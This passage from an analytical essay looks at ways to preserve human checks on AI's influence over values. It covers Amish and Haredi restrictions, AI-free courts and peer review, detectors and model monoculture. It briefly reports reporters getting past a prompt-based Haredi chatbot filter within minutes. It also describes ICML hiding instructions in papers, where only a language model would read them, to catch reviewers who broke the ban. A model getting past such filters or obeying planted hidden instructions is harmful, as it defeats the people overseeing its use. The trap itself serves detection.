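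Keeping later material out is difficult. Talkie could give details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite a filter meant to remove such text. Luo and colleagues traced a correct answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that a library had catalogued under the year its first volume appeared. Their most thoroughly tuned model recalled only 0.6% of events after 1913, even with generous scoring. But it recalled only 20% of earlier events by the same standard, so the low figure partly reflects poor recall overall. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may also have got in, and that these are harder to detect than facts.

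Modern AI also shapes these models during training, so a model meant to measure AI influence may contain some of it. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's answers while teaching talkie to follow instructions. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues took their example answers from old documents, but Claude wrote the first thousand questions to go with them.

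Even a perfectly clean model would reflect old books rather than the public of the time. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of the text for the 1913 model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that surviving text over-represents educated people with connections to institutions, and that talkie's answers do not establish what people believed in 1930. Researchers can check those answers against opinion polls only where a poll asked the same question, so they have nothing to check an answer about AI companions against. The earliest polls that Yakura and colleagues used date from 1936.

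Their experiment also found that consulting such a model changed people's picture of the past, though there was little sign that it led them to reconsider their own values. They asked 240 British and American adults how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. After talking with talkie and guessing its moral judgements, participants lowered their average rating from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who did the same with GPT-5.5 lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39. Holdouts who used a historical model to stay in touch with their traditions would be using AI.

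Unlike stored records, members of an AI-independent community can consider a new question, argue about it and answer for themselves. This is the best reason to accept the cost of keeping such a community going.

### Where the biology stops helping

Unlike insects in a refuge, people can leave in protest or behave differently because they know they are being observed, and nobody may place them there without their consent. Wheat regrown from Svalbard seed is much the same wheat, but people who learn about a lost custom by reading will adopt it only if they see some point in it, and will probably change it when they do.

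Values also spread differently from genes. A Bt refuge works because the crop kills offspring that inherit only one copy of the resistance gene. Nothing similar happens to people who hear both a chatbot's argument and a holdout's, and they may accept either or work out a third view. A persuasive idea can also spread through a village in a week, while genes take a generation to pass on. We therefore can't use the refuge share that protects a crop to estimate how many holdouts a society needs.

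Values, unlike copies of a gene, have no agreed unit for counting. To compare countries, *EvalMORAAL* converts the survey's ten-point ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and scores a missing answer or a "don't know" as 0. A country where half the people call an act never justifiable and the other half refuse to answer then scores −0.5, the same as if everyone had mildly disapproved. In a second survey, the answer "not a moral issue" also scores 0. Researchers who kept only these scores could not tell whether a moral conviction had weakened or people had stopped wanting to discuss it, so an archive of values needs to keep the original answers and the exact wording of the questions.

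## Religious communities that restrict technology

The Amish and the Haredim already place strict limits on technology, so researchers could use their communities instead of founding a new one. Both groups have large families and decades of practice in refusing technology that their neighbours adopt. But many of their rules concern devices, such as televisions and smartphones, and people can now reach a chatbot by calling a number from an ordinary telephone.

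### How an Amish church decides

The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, whose members travel by horse and buggy. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, a set of rules on matters from dress to computers. No central body sets these rules. North America had 3,285 districts in 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, knowing that the church may discipline or expel them if they break that promise, according to the college's account of the Ordnung.

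When a new device appears, church leaders usually ask members what they think before changing a rule, and they take disputed cases to a members' meeting. The bishop controls the agenda and, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, can refuse to consider a technology, although members who feel strongly can put considerable pressure on the leaders. Leaders may permit a device for a trial period or wait to see how it affects another district. Members review the whole Ordnung twice a year, two weeks before communion.

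Lindsay Ems, a media scholar, began visiting Amish settlements in Indiana in 2012. She spent three years among them and interviewed about 30 business and religious leaders. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes people who cared a great deal about what a device would do to their community and little about how it worked.

One settlement sent out about 100 construction crews every day that needed to make calls. Many members had already bought cell phones, but ministers feared that private texting would lead to affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The compromise was the black-box phone, a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or reach the internet, and it is awkward to carry. The whole crew shares it, so other people can hear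 the calls.

Other compromises were for office work. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a related horse-and-buggy church, built the Classic Word Processor, a computer that handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no modem, sound or games. A furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online used PcFreeMail, a service that let him exchange emails through his fax machine. He liked that it was slower than using the internet.

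Ems repeatedly met members who owned a cell phone even though their church forbade it. One minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account, and told her that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems does not regard this as hypocrisy because, in her view, members are free to fit tools to their work within limits that families and churches keep discussing.

*Tech-savvy Amish*, the historian David Weaver-Zercher's review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World, is less charitable. He compares her reading to saying that a son respects his father's values because he breaks the rules only when nobody is looking. In his account, ministers preach against phones and the internet but seldom stop business owners from using them unless someone forces them to act. A smartphone is also easier to hide from neighbours than a forbidden car. A district's Ordnung is therefore good evidence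 of what the church disapproves of, but weaker evidence of what its members use.

### Growth from within

Elizabethtown College estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish people, including children, in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years. At the average growth rate since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years. At the latest annual rate of 2.5%, or roughly 10,245 people, it would take 28, so growth may be slowing. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

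Very few outsiders join the Amish. Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched church directories covering about 90% of the North American Amish and found 154 adult converts in nearly a century, according to Amish America's article on their study. Many of the converts later left. The count omits people who came from closely related churches, but Anderson and Thiehoff expected them to be no more numerous. So few converts can bring in little AI influence, but researchers also could not enlarge an Amish group by sending it volunteers.

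Older research found that fewer than 6% of young people left the most traditional Amish groups, compared with about half in the most progressive, according to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. If couples in both had five children, the most traditional churches would more than double in a generation, while the most progressive would grow by about a quarter. The most traditional churches, which are the most likely to refuse AI, would then make up a growing share of the Amish.

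Donald Kraybill, a scholar of Amish society, linked the difference partly to distance from the outside world. Conservative Amish people tend to live in secluded places, and their restrictions can make the outside world seem intimidating. Young people in progressive Amish churches already live much like members of related churches that permit cars, so leaving requires less change.

### ChatGPT in Holmes County

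Holmes County, Ohio, has a higher concentration of Amish people than any other American county. The journalist Erik German visited it for *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), published in *New York Magazine*. German spent a Sunday with Daniel Wengerd, a minister in an Old Order church. Its members had decided together to forbid smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and filtered internet access. Wengerd had used a chatbot to write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed it did not sound like him.

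Lewis Wengerd, a younger relative, used AI without an internet connection. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, drawing on German's article, recounts that his employer, a concrete contractor, asked him to research an excavating machine when he had no computer at hand. Lewis carried a flip phone because his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT and put his questions to a lifelike artificial voice. He obeyed the smartphone ban but could still use AI.

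German found that people used chatbots mostly for business tasks, such as improving emails, reviewing contracts and creating spreadsheets. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company and told German that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The people German met had filtered internet access and used it almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. He is probably exposed to AI much less than a teenager with a smartphone, but a yes-or-no question about AI use would put both in the same category.

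Marcus Yoder, of the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimated for German that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. The settlement has around 40,000 people, so on Yoder's estimate fewer than 2,000 would have tried it.

This is one well-informed person's guess, and the total includes small children. It may miss teenagers with smartphones, as Amish America points out, and it leaves out anyone who has only telephoned a chatbot. But "tried" includes people who asked one question and never went back. Even if the true number were twice as high, nine in ten people in this large and fairly progressive settlement would never have tried generative AI. The share who have tried it is probably even lower in small, conservative settlements, but nobody seems to have measured it.

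### Haredi rulings against AI

Haredi leaders have acted against AI far more openly. The Haredim have no central authority either. Hasidim, a large part of the Haredi world, are divided into many groups, each led by a rebbe. Other Haredim, often called Lithuanian, look mainly to the heads of yeshivas, the academies where men study the Torah.

On 27 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, issued one of the first rulings on AI. It forbade all use of the technology, "even via a telephone". Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, counts 17 signatures on the notice and suspects that the court thought AI was a kind of unfiltered internet, which leading rabbis had already prohibited.

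A ruling against a single technology was unusual. Yossi Gestetner, a Hasidic marketing executive, said in The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* that New Square has about 10,000 inhabitants and every device found elsewhere. The closest precedent he could think of was a 1950s decree against television. Within days of the ruling, a member of another Hasidic group, Chabad, had launched Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Officially it gave no rulings on religious law, but Cooper notes that it answered such questions anyway.

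Gold reports in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that most Hasidic communities around New York banned AI outright that spring. The leaders of both branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, told their followers to keep away from it. Two companies that filter the internet for Haredi customers blocked every AI-powered site until they could find a way to filter the content.

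By January 2026 the main worry had become access to AI by telephone. New services let people call or text an AI from "kosher" phones, which Haredi authorities approve because they have filters or no browser. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January. They agreed on a communal fast of a full day for those who could manage it and half a day for others. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* says that schools were to use the day to warn against AI, and communities were to promote phones and phone lines that block it. A religious judge from Skver attended, nearly three years after Skver had forbidden AI by telephone. When Keene wrote, the organisers had not announced a date for the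 fast.

The meeting had no authority over communities that were not represented there. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. An Instagram post joked that the rabbis had produced the first "AI-generated fast".

In May 2026 the Satmar Rebbe gave an emergency address, broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. Tikvah's June 2026 newsletter identifies him as Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two Satmar branches. He said that families had kept out computers and smartphones by not bringing them home, but "this time there is no such solution", because even a kosher phone can connect to AI. Israel National News reports that he told his followers to distance themselves from any device that gives access to AI, and to report anyone they knew who used it. Byron describes a narrower demand,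 to avoid phones with preloaded AI applications. A family could refuse such a phone fairly easily, but avoiding every device that can connect to AI might mean giving up the telephone.

Teitelbaum had already issued strict instructions against AI in 2023. Three years later he spoke of "many victims", including boys, girls and married students, so by his own account the earlier instructions had not kept AI out.

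### Why Torah study has to be hard work

The Skver court mainly feared what a chatbot might show people, including obscenity and heresy. A perfect filter would remove that objection. The rabbis at Lakewood added objections that would apply even if all of a chatbot's answers were accurate and pious.

The central Haredi religious argument is about *ameilut*, or toil. The eleventh-century commentator Rashi taught that a life based on the Torah consists essentially of labouring to study it, and many Haredi men study in yeshivas well into adulthood. One Haredi leader told Keene that an AI could instantly produce a short talk on the Torah for a Sabbath meal, but that he wanted people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, because the process is part of what makes learning holy. He also said that when two Jews study together, a divine spark in each connects with the other, and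 that replacing one of them with a machine makes study sterile.

The rabbis also worried about relationships. One argued that people who get used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear will lose the ability to handle friction with a husband or wife. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi in Israel, worries about authority. He told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that when a chatbot is asked about religious law, it lists the opposing opinions and the user picks the easiest. A rabbi, he said, would never present the options and leave the choice to the questioner.

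The argument from toil applies much more clearly to study than to bookkeeping, and Hasidic thought also offers grounds for permitting language models. Cooper suggests treating them as *kelipat noga*, a mystical term for things that become holy or impure only when people use them.

The leaders of Ger, a Hasidic group, prohibited free conversation with an AI, even for earning a living, but allowed limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output, under the guidance of an oversight centre. A reference population could adopt the same rule. Hackenburg and colleagues changed people's opinions through conversation, and a program that only lays out invoices offers far less opportunity for such influence. The members would no longer be AI-free, but their values might still be fairly well insulated.

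### How well the bans hold

Reporters for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim tested a filter in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. At a computer centre for residents who have no computer at home, they used a machine with the strictest level of filtering. The filter worked by inserting instructions into the AI. Spiriton reports that they got round it within a few minutes. Posing as a yeshiva student, they asked whether to enlist in the army against their rabbis' orders, and the chatbot encouraged them to do so.

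Stricter filters can make AI less useful for work, so some people drop them. David, who is from a very conservative Lithuanian community, told Spiriton that several of his friends had done this, and that almost everyone in the community has internet access and consults ChatGPT. Haredi leaders had already faced a similar problem with the internet. In 2012 some 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn it. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the organisers originally wanted a total ban but soon settled for filtering. Online commerce now supports many Haredi families.

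The only survey figures come from an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. It found that 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week and two-thirds asked it about religious law, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The people who keep the rules most strictly are probably the hardest to reach with such a survey, so the true rate of use may be much lower. Even so, the survey, David's account and the rabbis' own complaints together make it unsafe to assume low exposure in any Haredi community that has not been studied directly.

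By February 2026, several kosher phone models blocked AI chatbots, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Orthodox educators. Blocking a small core set of numbers stops most calls to chatbots, though anyone can set up a new number that forwards to one. *AI Chatbots* also argues that people with ordinary internet access use AI for particular tasks and go elsewhere for news or the weather, while someone who has only a phone-based chatbot uses it for everything. If that is right, an hour of AI use could influence a member of an insulated community more than it influences an outsider, which should worry designers of reference populations.

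### Choosing holdouts from these communities

The Amish and the Haredim restrict technology to protect a way of life, so a community that finds AI useful and harmless will probably allow it. An Amish district could do so at its next review of the Ordnung, within about six months, and would not have to explain the decision to researchers.

No bishop or rabbi can commit all the Amish or all the Haredim to a study, so researchers would have to get agreement from one congregation at a time. Because each congregation decides for itself, some districts will allow AI years before their neighbours, which would let researchers compare people who are otherwise much alike. These comparisons would still need care, because a district that allows AI early may already have had different values.

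Researchers would also need a better measure of exposure than the community's rules. They could ask members, but admitting AI use is risky where people have a duty to report users. If 20 of 100 members use AI and half of those users deny it, researchers would count 90 non-users, 10 of whom actually use AI. A stricter rule might reduce AI use but make the remaining use harder to detect.

Some of the people whom AI affects most may leave their communities. Malki, who is 21, left an insular Hasidic community in Israel about a year before she spoke to Spiriton. She had grown up believing that everything outside was monstrous and was afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave. A chatbot answered her questions about work, relationships and how to tell her parents, and she said she could not imagine having left without it. A survey of the community today would not include her, so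 it would miss one of the largest effects AI had there. To capture such effects, researchers would have to keep interviewing people after they leave.

The most traditional Amish districts look like the best candidates for an early warning of changing values. Few of their young people leave, and many live in secluded places. They may also offer the small, separate groups that such a warning needs, since 54% of all Amish settlements consist of a single district. They would be a poor baseline for the rest of the country because, as Ems notes, Amish children receive relatively little formal education and the communities strictly enforce gender roles. Haredi communities seem to have let in more AI, but those that take the argument from toil seriously could serve as a reserve by preserving the practice of two people working through a hard text together and arguing about what it means.

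## Courts, peer review, exams and newsrooms that exclude AI

An institution can create an outside check by keeping AI out of one practice, such as judging a case or marking an exam, regardless of who takes part. This is much easier to arrange than a separate group of people because nobody has to change how they live. Many institutions have already done it for their own reasons.

Excluding AI from these settings also protects less. A student in a supervised exam may write every answer unaided after months of studying with a chatbot. The ban controls how the student produces the answers, but not what the student has already absorbed. Judges and reviewers are in the same position, since they have access to the same AI as everyone else outside work.

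### Judges

In April 2026 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, barred judges from using AI in any form of decision-making, as Prasad (2026) reported in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* adds that the ban includes drafting orders and applies even to AI output that a judge has reviewed, and that staff who break it may face disciplinary proceedings.

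Gujarat still allows AI for legal research, so AI can influence judgments through the precedents it selects. The High Court of Punjab and Haryana told judges not to use AI for research either, News Arena India reports.

In September 2026, Quebec's courts issued non-binding guidelines advising judges not to use generative AI to weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide an outcome or write the reasons for it, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate what they have already written. Four chief judges wrote in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) that judging is a deeply human act that generative AI cannot carry out, even in part, an objection that would still apply if AI became more accurate.

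Before the guidelines came out, 22 judges of Quebec's Superior Court had tried restricted AI assistants for 98 days. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), the judges used the writing assistant in more than half of their 893 sessions. Nineteen judges answered the final survey, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because people may not notice when AI influences them, as the Hong Kong experiment on moral ratings suggested.

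American judges seem to hold the same principle while using AI widely. *Judicial use of generative AI*, by the National Center for State Courts, reports that every judge interviewed was using generative AI and thought that judges must still make the decisions.

The AI misuse that comes to light usually involves something the AI made up. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a federal judge's order that named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and quoted phrases that were not in the law at issue. The judge said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that the court then published by mistake. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. In October 2026 an appeals court reassigned the case but imposed no sanction. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use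 of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports that a state tax officer in Gujarat admitted using AI to draft an order that relied on non-existent judgments.

Lawyers can look up a citation and find that it is false, but if a judge asks a chatbot which of two witnesses sounds more believable and then writes the judgment unaided, nobody else is likely to find out. This kind of use matters most for values. A New York bill described in Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) would punish careless errors. That would give judges a reason to check citations but do little to stop them from consulting a chatbot in this way.

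### Reviewers of grants and papers

Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has forbidden its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) announced the ban, and its *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated it. The stated reason is confidentiality. AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023) quotes the notice as saying that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool will send or store an application. A secure tool would largely remove that reason, so anyone relying on an existing ban as a long-term check needs to know why the institution adopted it.

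The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on using language models in peer review in 2026. Policy A banned them at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a finished review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on Policy A, but ICML did not impose it on reviewers who preferred Policy B.

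About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy, so the organisers could assign them at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,008 of these reviewers were assigned to the ban and 912 to limited use. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. The organisers also took a random tenth of the papers whose authors allowed AI and moved them to reviewers under the ban. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for those papers and 26.5% for the rest.

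AI therefore seems to have had little effect on reviewers' judgement, but AI use differed less between the two groups than their rules did. An AI-text detector classified 48% of the sampled reviews from the group banned from using AI as human-written, against 35% from the other group. If the ban changed only 13 reviews in 100, the experiment would show only about an eighth of any effect AI use had on scores. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends to about 0.07 points either way, so AI use could have changed scores by half a point without the experiment detecting it.

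Reviewers' own accounts suggest a much larger difference in AI use between the two policies. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban and 91.5% of those under Policy B said they had used a language model. On those figures, the experiment rules out an average effect of AI use on scores of more than about 0.1 points. Both calculations assume that the policy affected scores only through AI use. The difference between their results shows how much the estimate depends on measuring leakage accurately.

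Even if everyone had followed the rules, the experiment would not have tested AI's influence on values. Both groups were machine-learning researchers, who presumably use AI in the rest of their work. If that use had changed what they admire in a paper, it would have changed both groups' scores.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about which uses were allowed. But the ban also influenced many reviewers who complied with it. Among those who avoided AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy.

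### Exams, newsrooms and Wikipedia

Some universities have responded to AI-written essays by returning to handwritten and oral exams. Handwritten exams keep AI out because they are supervised. A student at home could copy a chatbot's answer by hand. In an oral exam, the examiner can also ask why the student gave an answer and follow up on the reply. Both methods exclude AI for a few hours at a time, which is enough to test what someone can do alone.

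News organisations cannot supervise reporters so closely and rely more on editors. In 2023 the Associated Press, an American news agency, told its journalists not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat its output as unvetted source material. A reporter could still ask a chatbot which story was worth pursuing.

Wikipedia's volunteers write unsupervised, so its editors look for traces of AI in the text. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows plain signs that someone posted chatbot text without reading it. These signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist, so, as in the courts, the rule catches people who are careless.

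### From disclosure to hidden text

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to ask people what they did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed AI in its 2026 reviews but required reviewers to disclose it. Kerala's High Court forbids using AI to reach any finding or judgment, and for other tasks it requires records of which tools were used and how a person checked the output, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Disclosure works only if people are honest. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they had used AI against their employer's rules, and more than half said they had hidden their use.

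Supervision depends less on people's honesty. Exam supervisors take away people's devices. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS is running an experiment in which it logs consenting reviewers' full exchanges with a language model. The logs could show whether a reviewer formed a view before consulting the model, which can't be determined from the finished review. They don't record the use of a second chatbot on the reviewer's phone.

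ICML hid instructions in papers under review to catch reviewers who used language models despite a ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's organisers, describes the method. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the PDF, which a language model would read but a person would not see, to include both phrases in the review. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review written under the ban.

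The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of them, 398 had papers at the conference that depended on their reviewing, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers. But the trap mostly catches people who give a model the whole PDF and paste in its answer. Anyone who rewords the answer can avoid detection, and the trap was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. The survey excluded reviewers who had been caught. If its respondents were typical of those who hadn't, the trap caught roughly one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban.

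### When a detector flags a text

A detector is a program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. It needs no trap and no cooperation, but its reliability depends on how common AI-written text is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Given 10,000 texts, it would produce these results:

| Share written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right | AI texts among those not flagged |
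|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.05% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. But when AI-written texts are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the many human texts can produce as many false flags as correct ones. This is the base-rate problem, and it is worst where people obey a ban. In a community where 99% of texts are human-written, about half of the accusations would be false.

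A researcher who only wants clean data can drop every flagged text, which puts them in a much better position than a disciplinary committee. In the bottom row, doing so loses 1% of the human writing and leaves five AI texts among about 9,800. The loss is harmless if false alarms are random, but it distorts the sample if they fall mainly on people with a particular style or background.

Researchers can also estimate what share of a group's texts AI wrote without judging each text individually. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of texts flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the bottom row, that gives (1.94% − 1%) / 94%, or 1%. When AI use is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If the true rate were 1.5%, the same share of flagged texts would give an estimate of only about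 0.5%.

Newer detectors may do considerably better than this example. Pangram tested its own detector on reviews from 2022, and it wrongly labeled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same 95% detection rate, 91% of flagged texts would be AI-written even if AI wrote only 1% of all texts. The company then classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed AI use if it was disclosed, so some of these reviews may have followed the rules.

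These error rates come from the detector's maker and from old reviews. They could rise if people who read a lot of chatbot prose begin to write like it. Detection is harder when a person wrote the text and a model polished it. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified such text as written by AI.

Detectors examine wording, which is the larger weakness for a check on values. They will probably miss a reviewer who asks a chatbot for its opinion and writes it up in their own words, and they may flag a reviewer who reaches an independent opinion and has a chatbot correct the grammar.

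### Deliberation without AI

Citizens' assemblies bring together dozens or hundreds of people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly is easier to insulate from AI than a court because it lasts only days or weeks and its organisers control the programme, though they would have to do more than collect participants' phones.

Staff may draft the briefing papers with AI, and experts may use it to prepare their testimony. Software that summarises each table's discussion can influence the next session by what it leaves out. Organisers could ask staff and experts to work without AI and publish their notes, and have people write the summaries by hand. For older questions, they could also use briefing papers from before late 2022.

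Assemblies can exclude AI from their sessions more easily than from their members' evenings. One short conversation with an AI can shift opinions, so an evening with a chatbot could influence members as much as a morning of testimony. If an assembly meets over several weekends, its members spend most of the time between sessions at home. A stricter design would keep them together for several consecutive days without their phones, but fewer people would be able or willing to take part.

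Even a phone-free week would not undo AI's earlier influence on participants. The opinion shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank by about 85% in five to ten months, so it halved every two to four months if it faded at a steady rate. At that rate, a week would remove very little of the influence, and removing three quarters of it would take four to seven months. Nobody knows whether these figures apply to values formed over years of daily AI use, which may fade more slowly or not at all.

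Deliberation can have lasting effects. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 randomly selected American voters to discuss five national issues over a long weekend. About a year later, the participants' voting still differed from that of a control group. This is evidence about political behaviour, and the opinions people form at such an event may fade even if their interest in politics does not. Organisers should therefore record members' views and reasons before they leave. If those views have changed a year later, the cause could be AI or ordinary fading, and only a comparison with members who stayed away from AI could separate the two.

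Organisers could also run assemblies on the same question and randomly choose which ones may use AI. They would need many assemblies, because people who talk to each other influence each other. An assembly of 100 people is therefore closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones.

### What an AI-free practice can check

A court or conference can randomly assign cases or papers to people working with or without AI. This is an advantage over studying the Amish or the Haredim, because nobody can randomly assign people to a religious upbringing. If enough people follow the rules, differences in the results show AI's effect within the task.

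A court that lets judges use AI could test its decisions by giving a random sample of finished cases to other judges, who would decide them without AI and without seeing the first result. Judges disagree with one another even without AI, so the court would need a second set of AI-free decisions on the same cases to measure how often that happens. If AI-assisted and AI-free judges disagreed on 18% of cases, and two AI-free judges disagreed on 15%, only the extra three percentage points could be attributed to AI. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of cases, but a few hundred could reveal a large one.

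AI-free practices can also preserve human skills. A judge who still weighs evidence unaided can notice when an AI assistant does it badly, and can keep working if the court withdraws the assistant. Deciding a sample of cases without AI each month might be enough to maintain the skill, though the courts did not design their rules to test this. These decisions would also give developers examples of human reasoning whose origin is known.

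Comparing AI-free decisions with AI-assisted ones would not reveal a change that judges bring into the courtroom. If everyday AI use made the whole profession more lenient towards fraud, both sets of decisions would become more lenient and would continue to agree. Researchers could look for such a change by giving the same case summaries every few years to people who avoid AI and to people who use it but put it aside for the task. If the two groups' answers diverged over time, the cause would lie outside the task, and AI use would be one possible explanation.

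## Using several different AI models as a check

Holdouts and AI-free courts require some people to do without AI, but another kind of outside check lets everyone keep using it. People use systems that differ enough that no single one shapes everyone's values. When two systems disagree, people know that at least one needs a closer look. This would cost little, since several companies already sell competing models, but it works only if the models really differ.

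The opposite is monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same AI system, or on systems that make the same mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. A country whose people use five different chatbots still has a monoculture if all five give the same bad advice.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

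Suppose there are three candidates and a firm gains only if it hires the best one. A firm's own ranking puts that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 61% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm's chances of hiring the best candidate are:

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
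|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance, slightly lower than the 44.2% it would have had if neither had adopted it. When the firms rank candidates separately, one can still hire a good candidate the other overlooks, which is not possible if both use the same ranking and overlook the same person.

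The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some better algorithm that both firms would adopt even though they would do better overall without it. The harm disappears if the algorithm is much better, because its accuracy outweighs the loss of a second independent ranking. The first condition fails in some common ranking models.

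The losses in these examples are small. The largest percentage loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan report is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that separate rankings are rarely independent in practice, because people and algorithms share many blind spots. In their simulations, a single system that averaged many estimates hired better people than firms using those estimates separately.

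Hedden and Raghavan took one objection more seriously. If everyone learns from the same record, an option that happens to do badly at first may never get another try. They proved that, over a long enough period, several groups that learn separately are more likely than one group that shares everything to reveal which of two options is better. This argument also applies to values, because communities learn partly by trying out ways of living. The case for averaging applies less well, because averaging five models' moral advice into one answer hides the disagreements that were supposed to serve as a warning.

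### How alike current models are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose the best of four answers to each. Most sets included answers that leaned opposite ways on one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey, which run from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The models then wrote their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o classified those answers.

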